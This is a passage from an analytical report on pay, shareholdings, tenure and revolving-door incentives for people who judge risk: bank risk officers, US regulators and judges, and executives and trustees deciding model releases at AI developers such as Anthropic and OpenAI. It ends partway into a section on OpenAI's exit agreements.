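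A bank that is already cautious might both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer, even if the officer does not cause the caution. This explanation has some support, because companies that had suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, which suggests that attitudes to risk were fairly fixed. Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences in attitude, but a change in attitude could still affect both risk-taking and the risk officer's power. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore ran a further test, predicting each company's index from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. The results were similar, and Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changing attitudes could not explain the whole pattern.

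The study provides much less evidence about pay. Companies had to disclose the pay of only their five highest-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was among them in only about a fifth of cases. For most of the rest, the researchers used a stand-in, such as a figure just below the fifth-highest earner's pay. When they tested pay separately from the board's oversight of risk, higher relative pay before the crisis was linked to higher profits during it, but the lower tail risk and the smaller share of bad loans were linked mainly to better board oversight. When they compared each company with itself from 1995 to 2010, neither measure alone was significantly linked to tail risk.

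Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied subprime mortgages, which lenders made to riskier borrowers and often sold to investors. A lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it. Using differences in how easily lenders could sell their loans, they found that stronger risk management departments partly offset this problem. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, the study measured a risk manager's power by their share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives. Borrowers defaulted less often where that share was larger.

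If the top five executives at a lender earn $20 million between them and the risk manager gets $3 million of it, the risk manager's share on this measure is 15 per cent, whether the $3 million is salary, bonus or shares. The result supports paying risk managers well compared with their colleagues, but it can't show whether a fixed salary works better than a bonus. High pay may attract more capable people or give them more standing in an argument with the head of lending. It may also be a sign that the lender already took risk seriously.

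Later research gives better evidence of cause and effect, though not on fixed pay. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015), Tobias Berg studied more than 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. The bank required a risk manager's approval for applications that its scoring system rated as risky. It changed the threshold during the period, so Berg could compare similar applications that did and did not go to a risk manager. Involving a risk manager cut the default rate by more than half. This is strong evidence for having a second person who can refuse a loan, however the bank pays that person.

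In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper describe an experiment in which Indian loan officers assessed real past loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers checked applications more carefully when they earned money for good loans and lost it for bad ones. When the scheme rewarded approvals more generously, they rated the same loans as less risky. Pay seems to have changed how they judged risk as well as which loans they approved.

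This experiment is evidence for paying by results when the results are known, since the experimenters could look up which borrowers had repaid. A chief risk officer also has to judge the risk of rare disasters that may take years to appear, and Holmström and Milgrom's argument for flat pay applies better to that part of the job. None of these studies compares bank risk officers on fixed salaries with equally senior officers who receive bonuses or shares.

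### Paul Moore and HBOS

Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS, which set out to grow fast. Paul Moore was its head of group regulatory risk and reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis. Moore says that he warned the board in July 2004 that the bank's focus on sales was out of balance with its controls, and that Ellis kept the warning out of the minutes. Moore lost his job at the end of that year.

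Moore and Crosby disagree about why Moore lost his job. Moore told the Sunday Herald that James Crosby, the chief executive, had fired him and had written in a memo that the decision was "mine and mine alone". He argued that the bank could not have made his post redundant, because the regulator required the post. Crosby told a parliamentary commission in 2012 that a restructuring had made the post redundant and that the bank had not removed Moore for challenging it. KPMG, the bank's auditor, investigated at HBOS's request. It found that Moore had not lost his job for being "excessively robust", according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*. Moore replied that an auditor paid by the bank was not independent, and that KPMG had failed to interview key witnesses.

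Whatever the reason for Moore's departure, later findings support much of his warning. The FCA and PRA concluded that HBOS's growth had outpaced its risk management. The bank failed mainly because it had made bad corporate and property loans and relied too heavily on borrowing from financial markets. It needed billions of pounds from the government, and Lloyds TSB took it over. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, which had supervised HBOS, resigned in February 2009 after Moore's evidence to Parliament became public.

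HBOS created the post of group risk director in January 2005 and gave it to Jo Dawson, whose background was in sales. Moore and Angela Smith, the head of financial and operational risk, had objected to the appointment. By the end of 2005 Ellis, Moore and Smith had left. Three people held the post in three years. Two had no previous experience in risk, the third had little in credit risk, and none stayed longer than 18 months before moving to another job in the bank. Dawson's next job was more senior. Risk directors who expect to return to the business so soon may not want to make enemies there, much like regulators who hope for jobs in industry.

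The group risk staff also could not veto decisions, Dawson told the parliamentary commission. She said her role "was not an authority, it was an influence". Her department found weaknesses in the bank's Australian business but could not get managers there to fix them. In late 2008, risk staff struggled to persuade senior managers, including their own risk director, that the corporate division should set aside more money for bad loans.

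The current pay rules would have barred HBOS from tying its divisional risk staff's pay to their divisions' results. They would not have given the group risk staff a veto or stopped the bank from appointing a risk director with no experience in risk. The rule that the board must approve a dismissal might have helped, but it might not have covered Moore, who ran only one part of the risk department. The board was also not well placed to protect him. Its chairman, Lord Stevenson, was eligible for a long-term performance bonus, and the FCA and PRA judged that he had at times lost some of the objectivity his role required.

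## The cases compared: what the rules stop, what they leave open and what they cost

No group of officials has every protection, and neither do risk officers in banks. Federal judges have the most secure pay and tenure but can own almost any shares. Many nuclear and drug regulators cannot own shares in the industries they oversee, but the president can fire the people who run their agencies.

| | Federal judges | NRC staff | FDA staff | Fed policymakers | Chief risk officers at large EU banks |
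|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Congress sets it and cannot cut it | Government salary | Government salary | Salary; no link to results or votes | Mostly salary, often with a bonus |
| Tenure | For life, barring impeachment | Civil-service protection for most staff; none for commissioners after *Slaughter* | Civil-service protection for most staff; none for the commissioner | 14-year terms for governors, with for-cause removal; five-year terms for regional presidents | The board must approve a removal |
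| Holdings | No ban; judges step aside from cases involving their shares | Ban on listed securities for senior and many technical staff | Ban on companies with at least 10% of sales from regulated products; looser for junior staff | Ban on buying individual shares and on owning bank shares and most bonds | No ban; large bonuses come partly in the bank's shares |
| Trading | No special limits, but public reports of most trades over $1,000 | No special limits on permitted securities | No special limits on permitted securities | 45 days' notice, approval, blackouts and a one-year holding period | No hedging of shares received as pay |
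| Family | Shares of spouse and minor children count | Ban covers spouse and minor children | Ban covers spouse and minor children | Rules cover spouse and minor children | Pay rules cover only the officer |
| Later jobs | No cooling-off law | Limits on representing others, not on taking jobs | Limits on representing others, not on taking jobs | Governors who leave early must wait two years to join a member bank | No general limit |
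| Enforcement | Conflict-checking software and public disclosure | Certification forms and disclosure reports | Disclosure reports; occasional prosecution | Ethics officers collect brokerage statements | The bank's board and its supervisor |

Lawmakers and agencies wrote most of these rules in response to a particular fear or scandal: royal pressure on colonial judges, frequent recusals at the NRC, pandemic trading at the Fed and the 2008 crisis in banking.

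Rules on later jobs are weak in every case. This matters least for judges, who rarely need another job. A judge who retires at 65 after 15 years on the bench keeps a full salary for life.

### The 2022 review of officials' shares

In October 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* published the most comprehensive review yet of executive-branch officials' investments (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Staff of The Wall Street Journal*, 2023). It drew on more than 31,000 disclosure forms that about 12,000 officials at 50 agencies filed for 2016 to 2021. More than 2,600 of the officials, over one in five, reported investments in companies that were lobbying their agencies at the time.

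That figure shows only how often a conflict could have arisen. A large agency deals with hundreds of companies, and it could include an official even if the company was lobbying another office about something else. In most of the cases the newspaper identified, ethics officials had certified that the employee followed the rules.

More than 60 officials at five agencies traded a company's shares shortly before their own department announced an enforcement action against it. This is more worrying, but the forms listed over 315,000 trades, and some would have fallen just before an announcement by chance. Testing for inside knowledge would require comparing these trades with the same officials' trades at other times.

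A scientist in the Defense Department's testing office bought $20,700 of Lockheed Martin shares in August and September 2021. His division oversaw tests of the company's F-35 jet, and on 24 September the department announced a $1 billion order for more F-35s. The shares rose 1.1 per cent the next trading day, which would have earned him about $230. He said he had no inside knowledge of the contract.

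A Fed economist's husband made much more on shares in a cannabis company. He bought at least $480,005 of them in September 2018, a few months after the Fed's chair had called for a clearer policy on banking for such businesses, and they had nearly doubled by the time he sold them in October. A Fed spokeswoman said that the economist had no part in the policy, and that the trades would still be lawful under the 2022 rules because the economist was not senior enough to be covered by the strictest ones.

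The review also showed that investment rules vary by agency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission bans its officials from investing in utilities and natural gas companies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose pollution rules affect many of the same companies, has no agency-wide ban. Nearly one in three of its senior officials reported investments in companies that were lobbying the agency.

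Officials who break the general conflict-of-interest law seldom face charges. In one of two recent cases at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between employers and workers, the head of the Oakland office owned Tesla shares while her office pursued complaints against the company. The board's inspector general found a violation, but prosecutors declined the case, and she received extra training.

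The other case concerned William Emanuel, a board member whose investments gave him conflicts in five cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump NLRB Member's Conflicts Broke Law, Inspector General Alleges* (2022). Prosecutors again declined to bring charges, and nobody alleged that he had set out to profit. But the parties to one dispute lost a two-year-old ruling through no fault of their own. The board threw it out in August 2022 because Emanuel had owned ExxonMobil shares when he took part in the decision, as Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Tosses ExxonMobil Decision Where Trump Member Had Stock* (2022) reported.

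A former EPA official agreed to pay nearly $22,000 to settle conflict-of-interest allegations, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Former U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Official Agrees to Pay Nearly $22,000*. But prosecutors declined to pursue the head of the EPA's air office, who had not disclosed shares in the paint maker Sherwin-Williams before he influenced a rule that affected it. They saw no evidence of wilful misconduct, according to EHN's *EPA air office leader broke ethics rules by not disclosing stock holdings*.

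### Whether officials profit from what they know

Debates about officials' shares often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that officials profit from what they learn at work, that their shares influence their decisions, and that a ban would prevent both.

The best-known study of regulators' profits concerns the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In March 2009 its inspector general reported questionable trading by two enforcement lawyers, and later told Congress that the agency had no system that could track its employees' trades. From August 2010 the SEC barred staff from trading shares in companies under investigation, required approval for each trade, and had brokers send it records of the trades.

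*Stock Trades of SEC Employees* (Rajgopal and White, 2017) uses records of about 7,000 trades, worth $65 million, from August 2009 to December 2011. Employees' trades beat the market by about 5 per cent a year, and by 8 per cent in American shares. The shares they sold tended to fall afterwards, but the shares they bought did not do unusually well.

The average employee traded only about $7,000 of securities a year and gained roughly $600 from beating the market, about a twentieth of what corporate insiders make from insider trading. The SEC had removed names and job titles from the data, so the researchers could not tell whether the people who sold before bad news had worked on the cases concerned. They acknowledged that SEC staff might simply be good at reading company accounts.

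The SEC offered another explanation. Staff had to sell their shares in a company when the agency assigned them to a secret investigation of it. Fortune's *Does the SEC force its employees to insider trade?* (2014) pointed out that the agency's compliance staff approved such sales. Rajgopal and White's published article, *Stock Trades of Securities and Exchange Commission Employees* (2017), questioned the policy.

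Suppose a lawyer owns $10,000 of shares in a company when her manager assigns her to a secret investigation of its accounts. She sells them, as the rule requires. The investigation becomes public three months later, and the shares fall 20 per cent. By obeying an ethics rule, she has avoided a $2,000 loss, which the buyer of her shares has suffered instead. The agency could have prevented this by giving the case to someone who owned no shares in the company. Rajgopal and White preferred a ban on trading individual shares, which some law and accounting firms already impose.

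Newer research on members of Congress suggests that trading profits depend on what a person knows and can influence. Chen and Sacerdote (2026), in *Capital in the Capitol*, found that members' portfolios at best matched the market after Congress tightened its disclosure rules in 2012. Their trades followed professional recommendations and the mood of small investors. But Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, found that members who became leaders had done no better than similar colleagues beforehand, then outperformed them by 47 percentage points a year. Leaders also tended to sell a company's stock before regulatory action against it.

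These findings are compatible because there are too few leaders to change the average much. The leaders are also unlikely to have been better investors all along, because the comparison is with their own results before promotion. In the executive branch, ProPublica identified officials who sold shares shortly before tariff announcements but found no evidence that they had used confidential information.

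### Whether shares influence decisions

There is little direct evidence on whether regulators' own shares change what they decide. The NLRB allows an unusual test because it assigns cases at random to three-member panels. *The Outer Limits of Bureaucratic Neutrality* (Peterson, 2016) compared members' votes from 2011 to 2014 with their investments. Members were less likely to side with an employer if they owned more shares in other companies in its sector.

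Peterson's explanation is that members were punishing competitors. A member who owns shares in one supermarket chain must step aside from its cases but may still rule against a rival chain. The result is only suggestive. Peterson had also offered the opposite prediction, that members would favour employers in those sectors to create helpful precedents, so a clear result in either direction would have supported the theory. The board assigned its cases at random, but members chose their own investments, and a board of five has few portfolios to compare.

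Studies of Congress find votes and favours that match members' interests. North Carolina State University's *Study Suggests Financial Holdings Influenced Key Votes for House Lawmakers* (2020) reports that Peterson and Christian Grose concluded that House members' shares affected their votes on financial regulation. But a member who thinks well of banks might both invest in them and vote to regulate them less.

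Tahoun (2014), in *The role of stock ownership by US Members of Congress*, found that members owned more shares in companies that contributed to their campaigns. Companies with the strongest link between shareholdings and contributions won more government contracts. When members sold their shares, those companies stopped contributing to them and lost future contracts. The evidence from sales is closer to a test of cause and effect because it follows what happened afterwards, but members choose when to sell, and they might have sold because they expected the company to do worse.

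Members of Congress also have more freedom than regulators. The FDA's outside advisers are a closer comparison, but the studies of their votes were no more conclusive.

### What a ban can and cannot prevent

If everyone obeyed a ban, nobody could profit from the forbidden shares or favour a company because they owned them. But nobody seems to have tested whether bans improve decisions. A good test would compare decisions at the same agency before and after a ban. The SEC's records cover too little time before its 2010 rules to allow such a comparison even for trading.

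A ban on a whole industry can prevent conflicts of interest that recusal often misses. In a later article, Peterson describes "penumbral" conflicts, in which officials have no stake in the company they are regulating but own other investments that their decisions about it could affect. The bans at the NRC and the FDA prevent many of these conflicts because they also cover the company's competitors.

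Bans still fail when officials misunderstand or ignore them. Malcolm Bertoni ran the FDA's planning office for 11 years, and he and his wife owned shares in about 70 companies on the agency's forbidden list. His lawyer told the *Journal* that the FDA's ethics office had wrongly told Bertoni his managed accounts were exempt. NOTUS reported that the EPA official in charge of chemical safety acquired shares in fossil-fuel and power companies after promising to avoid conflicts of interest. His spokesman blamed the stockbroker, as Adriana Kugler had blamed her husband.

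Officials can also move assets outside the rules. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, agreed to give up his stake in Cerberus, the investment firm he co-founded. According to ProPublica, his ethics agreement allowed him to put assets into trusts for his adult children. That is legal because the federal rules cover only minor children, but most parents would still care what happened to the money.

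### Later jobs as deferred pay

Most officials' salaries stop when they leave office, but their decisions may still affect them financially. If a company hires former officials according to how they treated it, the job in effect pays them for those decisions a few years later.

Suppose a drug reviewer earns $150,000 and could earn $300,000 at a drug company. If a lenient record raised the chance of an offer from 20 to 30 per cent, that record would be worth, on average, $15,000 for each year in the new job, or $75,000 over five years. The average SEC employee, gaining $600 a year from trading, would need 125 years to gain as much. But if companies preferred to hire rigorous reviewers, the same $75,000 would reward rigour instead.

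In a 2016 letter to *The BMJ*, a medical journal, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad studied how many FDA reviewers made this move, looking at 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. Time's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?* adds that the researchers could not trace the other 11. The share of all 55 who went to industry was therefore between 27 and 47 per cent.

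Prasad worried that the prospect of such a career would make you "less likely to put your foot down" as a reviewer. The study shows that this incentive exists, but it did not examine reviewers' decisions, so it does not show how they respond to it. It found no impropriety, as The Scientist's *Q&A* noted.

Companies also pay some outside advisers after the advice is given, which a conflict check before the meeting cannot detect. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that drug companies paid 66 of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on approvals, a figure that probably comes from *Science* magazine's investigation of such payments.

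### Lenient patent examiners and tough prosecutors

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many of the examiners who decide patent applications later join the law firms that file them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

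Examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 per cent more patents to their future employers. If an examiner would normally grant 60 of every 100 applications, a future employer would get about 68 to 71. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which suggests they were trying to please several possible employers.

Tabakovic and Wollmann tested other explanations. The office allocates applications within each technical field more or less at random, so examiners could not easily pick strong applications from firms they liked. The researchers also compared how the same examiner treated different firms, to remove the effect of some examiners being more generous than others. Leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left, unlike those who stayed, also favoured firms near the university they had attended,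 where they were more likely to look for work.

The extra patents appear to have been worse, since later patents cited those granted to an examiner's future employer 21 to 27 per cent less often. This can happen without an explicit deal, because an examiner may avoid annoying a firm that might be hiring.

Lawyers at the SEC behaved differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent left for private law firms. The researchers measured how tough each lawyer was by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

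SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in defence against the agency had been tougher while they worked there. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than one with a typical amount, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages in the lawyer's earlier cases. Such firms may want lawyers who have shown they can win hard cases. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, which is some evidence against the explanation that able lawyers get both better results and better jobs.

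There were some signs of leniency. Outcomes were weaker on some measures for future defence specialists based in Washington and for lawyers who later joined firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts inside the agency may matter more in those jobs than courtroom skill. The study covered only cases the SEC had filed, so it could not detect lawyers who dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) called the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

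The two studies can both be right. A defence firm that sees an SEC lawyer build a difficult case will want to hire that skill. A patent firm wants patents granted, and an examiner who keeps refusing them shows little that the firm would pay for. The patent study is stronger because it compares each examiner's decisions across firms, but it covers junior staff making routine decisions with little supervision. Drug and reactor reviewers could resemble either group, depending on whether companies hire them for their technical skill or their contacts.

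### Cooling-off rules

American law mostly limits what former officials may do in a new job. It seldom restricts which job they may take. Under section 207 of the federal criminal code, former executive-branch employees may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as one company's drug application, in which they took part personally and substantially. For two years, they also may not do so on specific matters they were responsible for in their last year in government. For one year, senior officials may not contact their old agency to seek official action for anyone else. Cabinet members may not lobby senior officials across the executive branch for two years.

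An FDA reviewer may therefore join a drug's maker the day after leaving the agency. The reviewer could not argue for that drug before the FDA but could advise colleagues on how best to do so. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined a large law firm, the one-year rule stopped him from appearing before the SEC in person. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still give advice behind the scenes.

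The SEC also requires former employees to file a notice if they represent a client before it within two years of leaving, according to The New York Times. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 such notices over five years. Former staff filed some of them within days of leaving, Chicago Booth reported.

Banking has stricter rules. A senior examiner who has recently overseen a bank may not take paid work there for a year. Fed governors may not work for a member bank for two years after leaving, unless they served the full term for which the Senate confirmed them. That exception rewards governors for staying, but a governor near the end of a full term can still plan to take a bank job right after leaving.

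### What the rules cost

The pay gap with industry is the easiest cost to measure. In 2024, a patent examiner with two years on the job typically earned between $75,000 and $104,000, including bonuses. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that private firms paid $100,000 or more to former examiners without a law degree, and up to $160,000 to new patent attorneys. They say this gap is one of the main reasons examiners leave.

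Longer cooling-off periods would make the gap matter more. deHaan and colleagues warned that if the SEC stopped its staff from leaving for private-sector jobs, it would probably have to pay more or accept weaker recruits. Tabakovic and Wollmann made a similar point and added that hope of a later job may make examiners work harder. These predictions are reasonable, but neither study measured how many people a ban would deter.

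The evidence on departures is mostly individual cases. When the FDA discovered its mistake about Bertoni's shares in 2019, he retired instead of selling them. His lawyer said he had considered the tax, his retirement plans and other personal factors. Brenda Fitzgerald resigned as director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in January 2018 because she owned complex investments that kept her out of too much of the agency's work. Her case is at least as much an argument for selling early as evidence that the rules drive officials out, since recusal led to her resignation. She had also traded tobacco securities a month into the job.

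In 2005 the National Institutes of Health, the main American medical research agency, banned its scientists from consulting for drug companies and restricted senior employees' shares in them. In a survey that the *Washington Post* reported the following year, nearly 40 per cent of the agency's research scientists said they were looking for other jobs, or considering it, because of the new rules. But people who say they may leave often stay, and the loss of consulting income probably mattered more to most of the scientists than the limits on shares.

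Refused appointments are even harder to count, because agencies don't keep records of people who never applied. Former officials and recruiters often say that ethics rules deter good candidates, but this is testimony, some of it from people who want looser rules. Kevin Warsh agreed to sell more than $100 million of investments to lead the Fed, but few posts are as prestigious.

Some rules also cost officials far more than others. An official who swaps drug shares for a diversified fund gives up little expected return, and a certificate of divestiture can defer the tax. A two-year ban on jobs that pay $150,000 a year more than the official could otherwise earn would cost them $300,000. To make up for that over five years of service, the agency would have to raise the official's salary by $60,000 a year.

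## Who judges risk at AI developers, and how they are paid

At Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and ChatGPT models, the chief executive makes management's final decision on whether a new model is safe enough to release. Directors can overrule that decision, at least on paper. Many of the people involved in these decisions own shares in their company or receive them as pay. The main exceptions are the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, outsiders who elect most of the company's board and are not allowed to own its stock directly.

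### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's staff test each new model and write up the dangers in a risk report. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment and the plans based on it are adequate, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks other developers' systems already pose.

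Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps to oversee model safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that in October 2026 the committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer quoted in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), had seen no explicit requirement for management to let the board decide on a disputed release.

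OpenAI's rules are clearer about who can block a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides. A Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and an agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 gives it this power. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

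Many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, and the foundation owns 26 per cent of the company. If a halted release cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation would lose $2.6 billion. The foundation's directors therefore have an institutional interest much like that of the mayor in *Tumey v. Ohio*, who was responsible for his village's finances. Delaware's attorney general obtained a partial remedy in 2025. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not its shareholders' profits, but the remedy does not limit what directors may own.

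Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, publishes the least about who decides. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies and does not name a person with the final say. An earlier version gave three councils as examples, including the AGI Safety Council, which is led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The framework does not give anyone outside Google the power to stop a release.

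### Salaries and shares

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus an unspecified amount of equity. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. If the head of preparedness received the average, equity would make up about 73 per cent of the package. Under European guidelines, most of a bank risk officer's pay should be fixed.

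Suppose this officer had built up $4.5 million of shares over three years and then advised against a release. If the delay cut OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, the officer would lose $225,000, or about five months' salary.

Altman received no shares when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to press reports at the time, so he may have had less direct interest in the share price than the staff who advised him. But he has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI, which gives him an indirect financial interest. OpenAI has not published a list of its directors' shareholdings.

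The stakes at Anthropic are much larger, because the founders still run it. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, received $16.4 million, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan (2026). They already owned far more. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares. Each holding is worth just under $20 billion at the $83 price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

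Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. A decision that lowered the share price by 1 per cent would cost someone with a founder's stake about $200 million. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would reduce that personal loss to about $40 million, but a founder might still care how much the charities received.

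Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes the pay of only a few top executives, and the leaders of DeepMind's safety councils are not among them. US job adverts for safety researchers at DeepMind usually give a salary range and mention a bonus and equity without stating amounts. Alphabet earns a lot from advertising and cloud computing, so delaying a model would probably affect its share price less than it would affect Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

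### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 because ordinary company law makes directors answer only to shareholders. Anthropic argued that AI could greatly harm or benefit people who never buy anything from the company and so have no say in what it does. The trust's legal duty is to pursue Anthropic's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It has no particular person as its beneficiary.

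Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Anthropic says they also have no share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service, but it does not state the amount in its announcements. The description "financially disinterested" does not cover the directors they elect.

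The word "directly" means a trustee could still own a little of Anthropic through a broad stock-market fund, just as a nuclear regulator's fund may include some reactor companies.

The trust's power comes from a single share in a company with five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
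| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose them without anyone else's support.

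Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which the other trustees can renew indefinitely, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The company's board chose the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have filled vacancies by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that short terms make trustees face regular review by their peers.

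Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, joined the trust in the summer of 2026. Fed governors serve 14-year terms, but as a trustee he needs the other trustees' support every year to stay on. The company's managers cannot vote him out, which is an important protection, but a trustee who quarrelled with the others could soon lose his position, as could a state judge who has to seek reappointment.

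The other trustees in late 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat, last held by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, was empty. He had joined the trust only that January, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

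Cuéllar's move shows that a ban on owning shares does not stop a trustee from becoming a well-paid executive at the company a few months later, though nothing suggests that he went easy on the company as a trustee. By contrast, a Fed governor who leaves early must wait two years before working for a member bank.

### Whether the trust could overrule the founders

For most of the trust's existence, outsiders could not judge how strong it was, because Anthropic did not publish the agreement that governs it. On 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz, still called the trust opaque and said its terms were undisclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus four days later.

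Critics had worried most about a clause that lets shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend it in 2023:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the board could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of shareholders could impose a change on the trustees.

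The trust now has that power, so the second route should be closed. The third worried the critics, because trustees who blocked a profitable model might lose their powers to the shareholders whose profits they had reduced. Neither Morley and colleagues nor Anthropic, in its own account that year, gave the size of the majority.

When Anthropic announced the trust, it called the arrangement an experiment and wrote that such arrangements are rarely right on the first try. It included the clause so that the trust could be changed but not easily undone, and designed the required majority to grow as the trust gained power. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, hold non-voting shares, which limits their ability to use the clause. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement among several parties.

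The filing revealed another limit on the trust, which applies to one of its four board seats. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice of director for that seat, or a removal without cause, and send the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report. The trust therefore fully controls three seats, the same number as the founders, and the seventh could decide a dispute between them. KSL reported that Daniela Amodei is on the nominating committee.

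Suppose the trustees wanted to give that seat to a scientist who had called for a pause in training new models. The committee could object, and employees would then choose. Many employees own Anthropic shares, so people who would lose money from a pause might settle a disagreement between the disinterested trustees and the founders. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is true for the seventh seat, though many employees joined because they were worried about AI, and they might side with the trustees.

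An empty board seat also weakens the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter in force in early October let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied board vote. The trust had filled only three of its four seats at the time, so if its three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Amodei could have decided the matter.

Outside shareholders would struggle to enforce the trust agreement in court. Sharma explains that they must together hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing and throughout the case. At Anthropic, a stake that size would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders can each enforce the agreement too, but the public, whose interests the trust is meant to protect, cannot.

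Mowshowitz also objects that the trust looks like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, who left in 2024 for a government post and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. None of the four trustees in late 2026 had made a career in AI safety. Trustees can ask Anthropic for information and expert help, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. A panel with little technical knowledge would depend heavily on what managers chose to explain.

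Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme risks and leave daily decisions to managers, not to approve each model. For example, the trustees would make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test models carefully instead of rushing to be first. On that view, trustees need to be good at choosing directors more than they need technical skill. The trust has appointed several directors, but there is no public record of it opposing the founders over a release, so it is unclear whether it would win such a dispute.

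### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best evidence that a company can use shares to silence its staff comes from OpenAI. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

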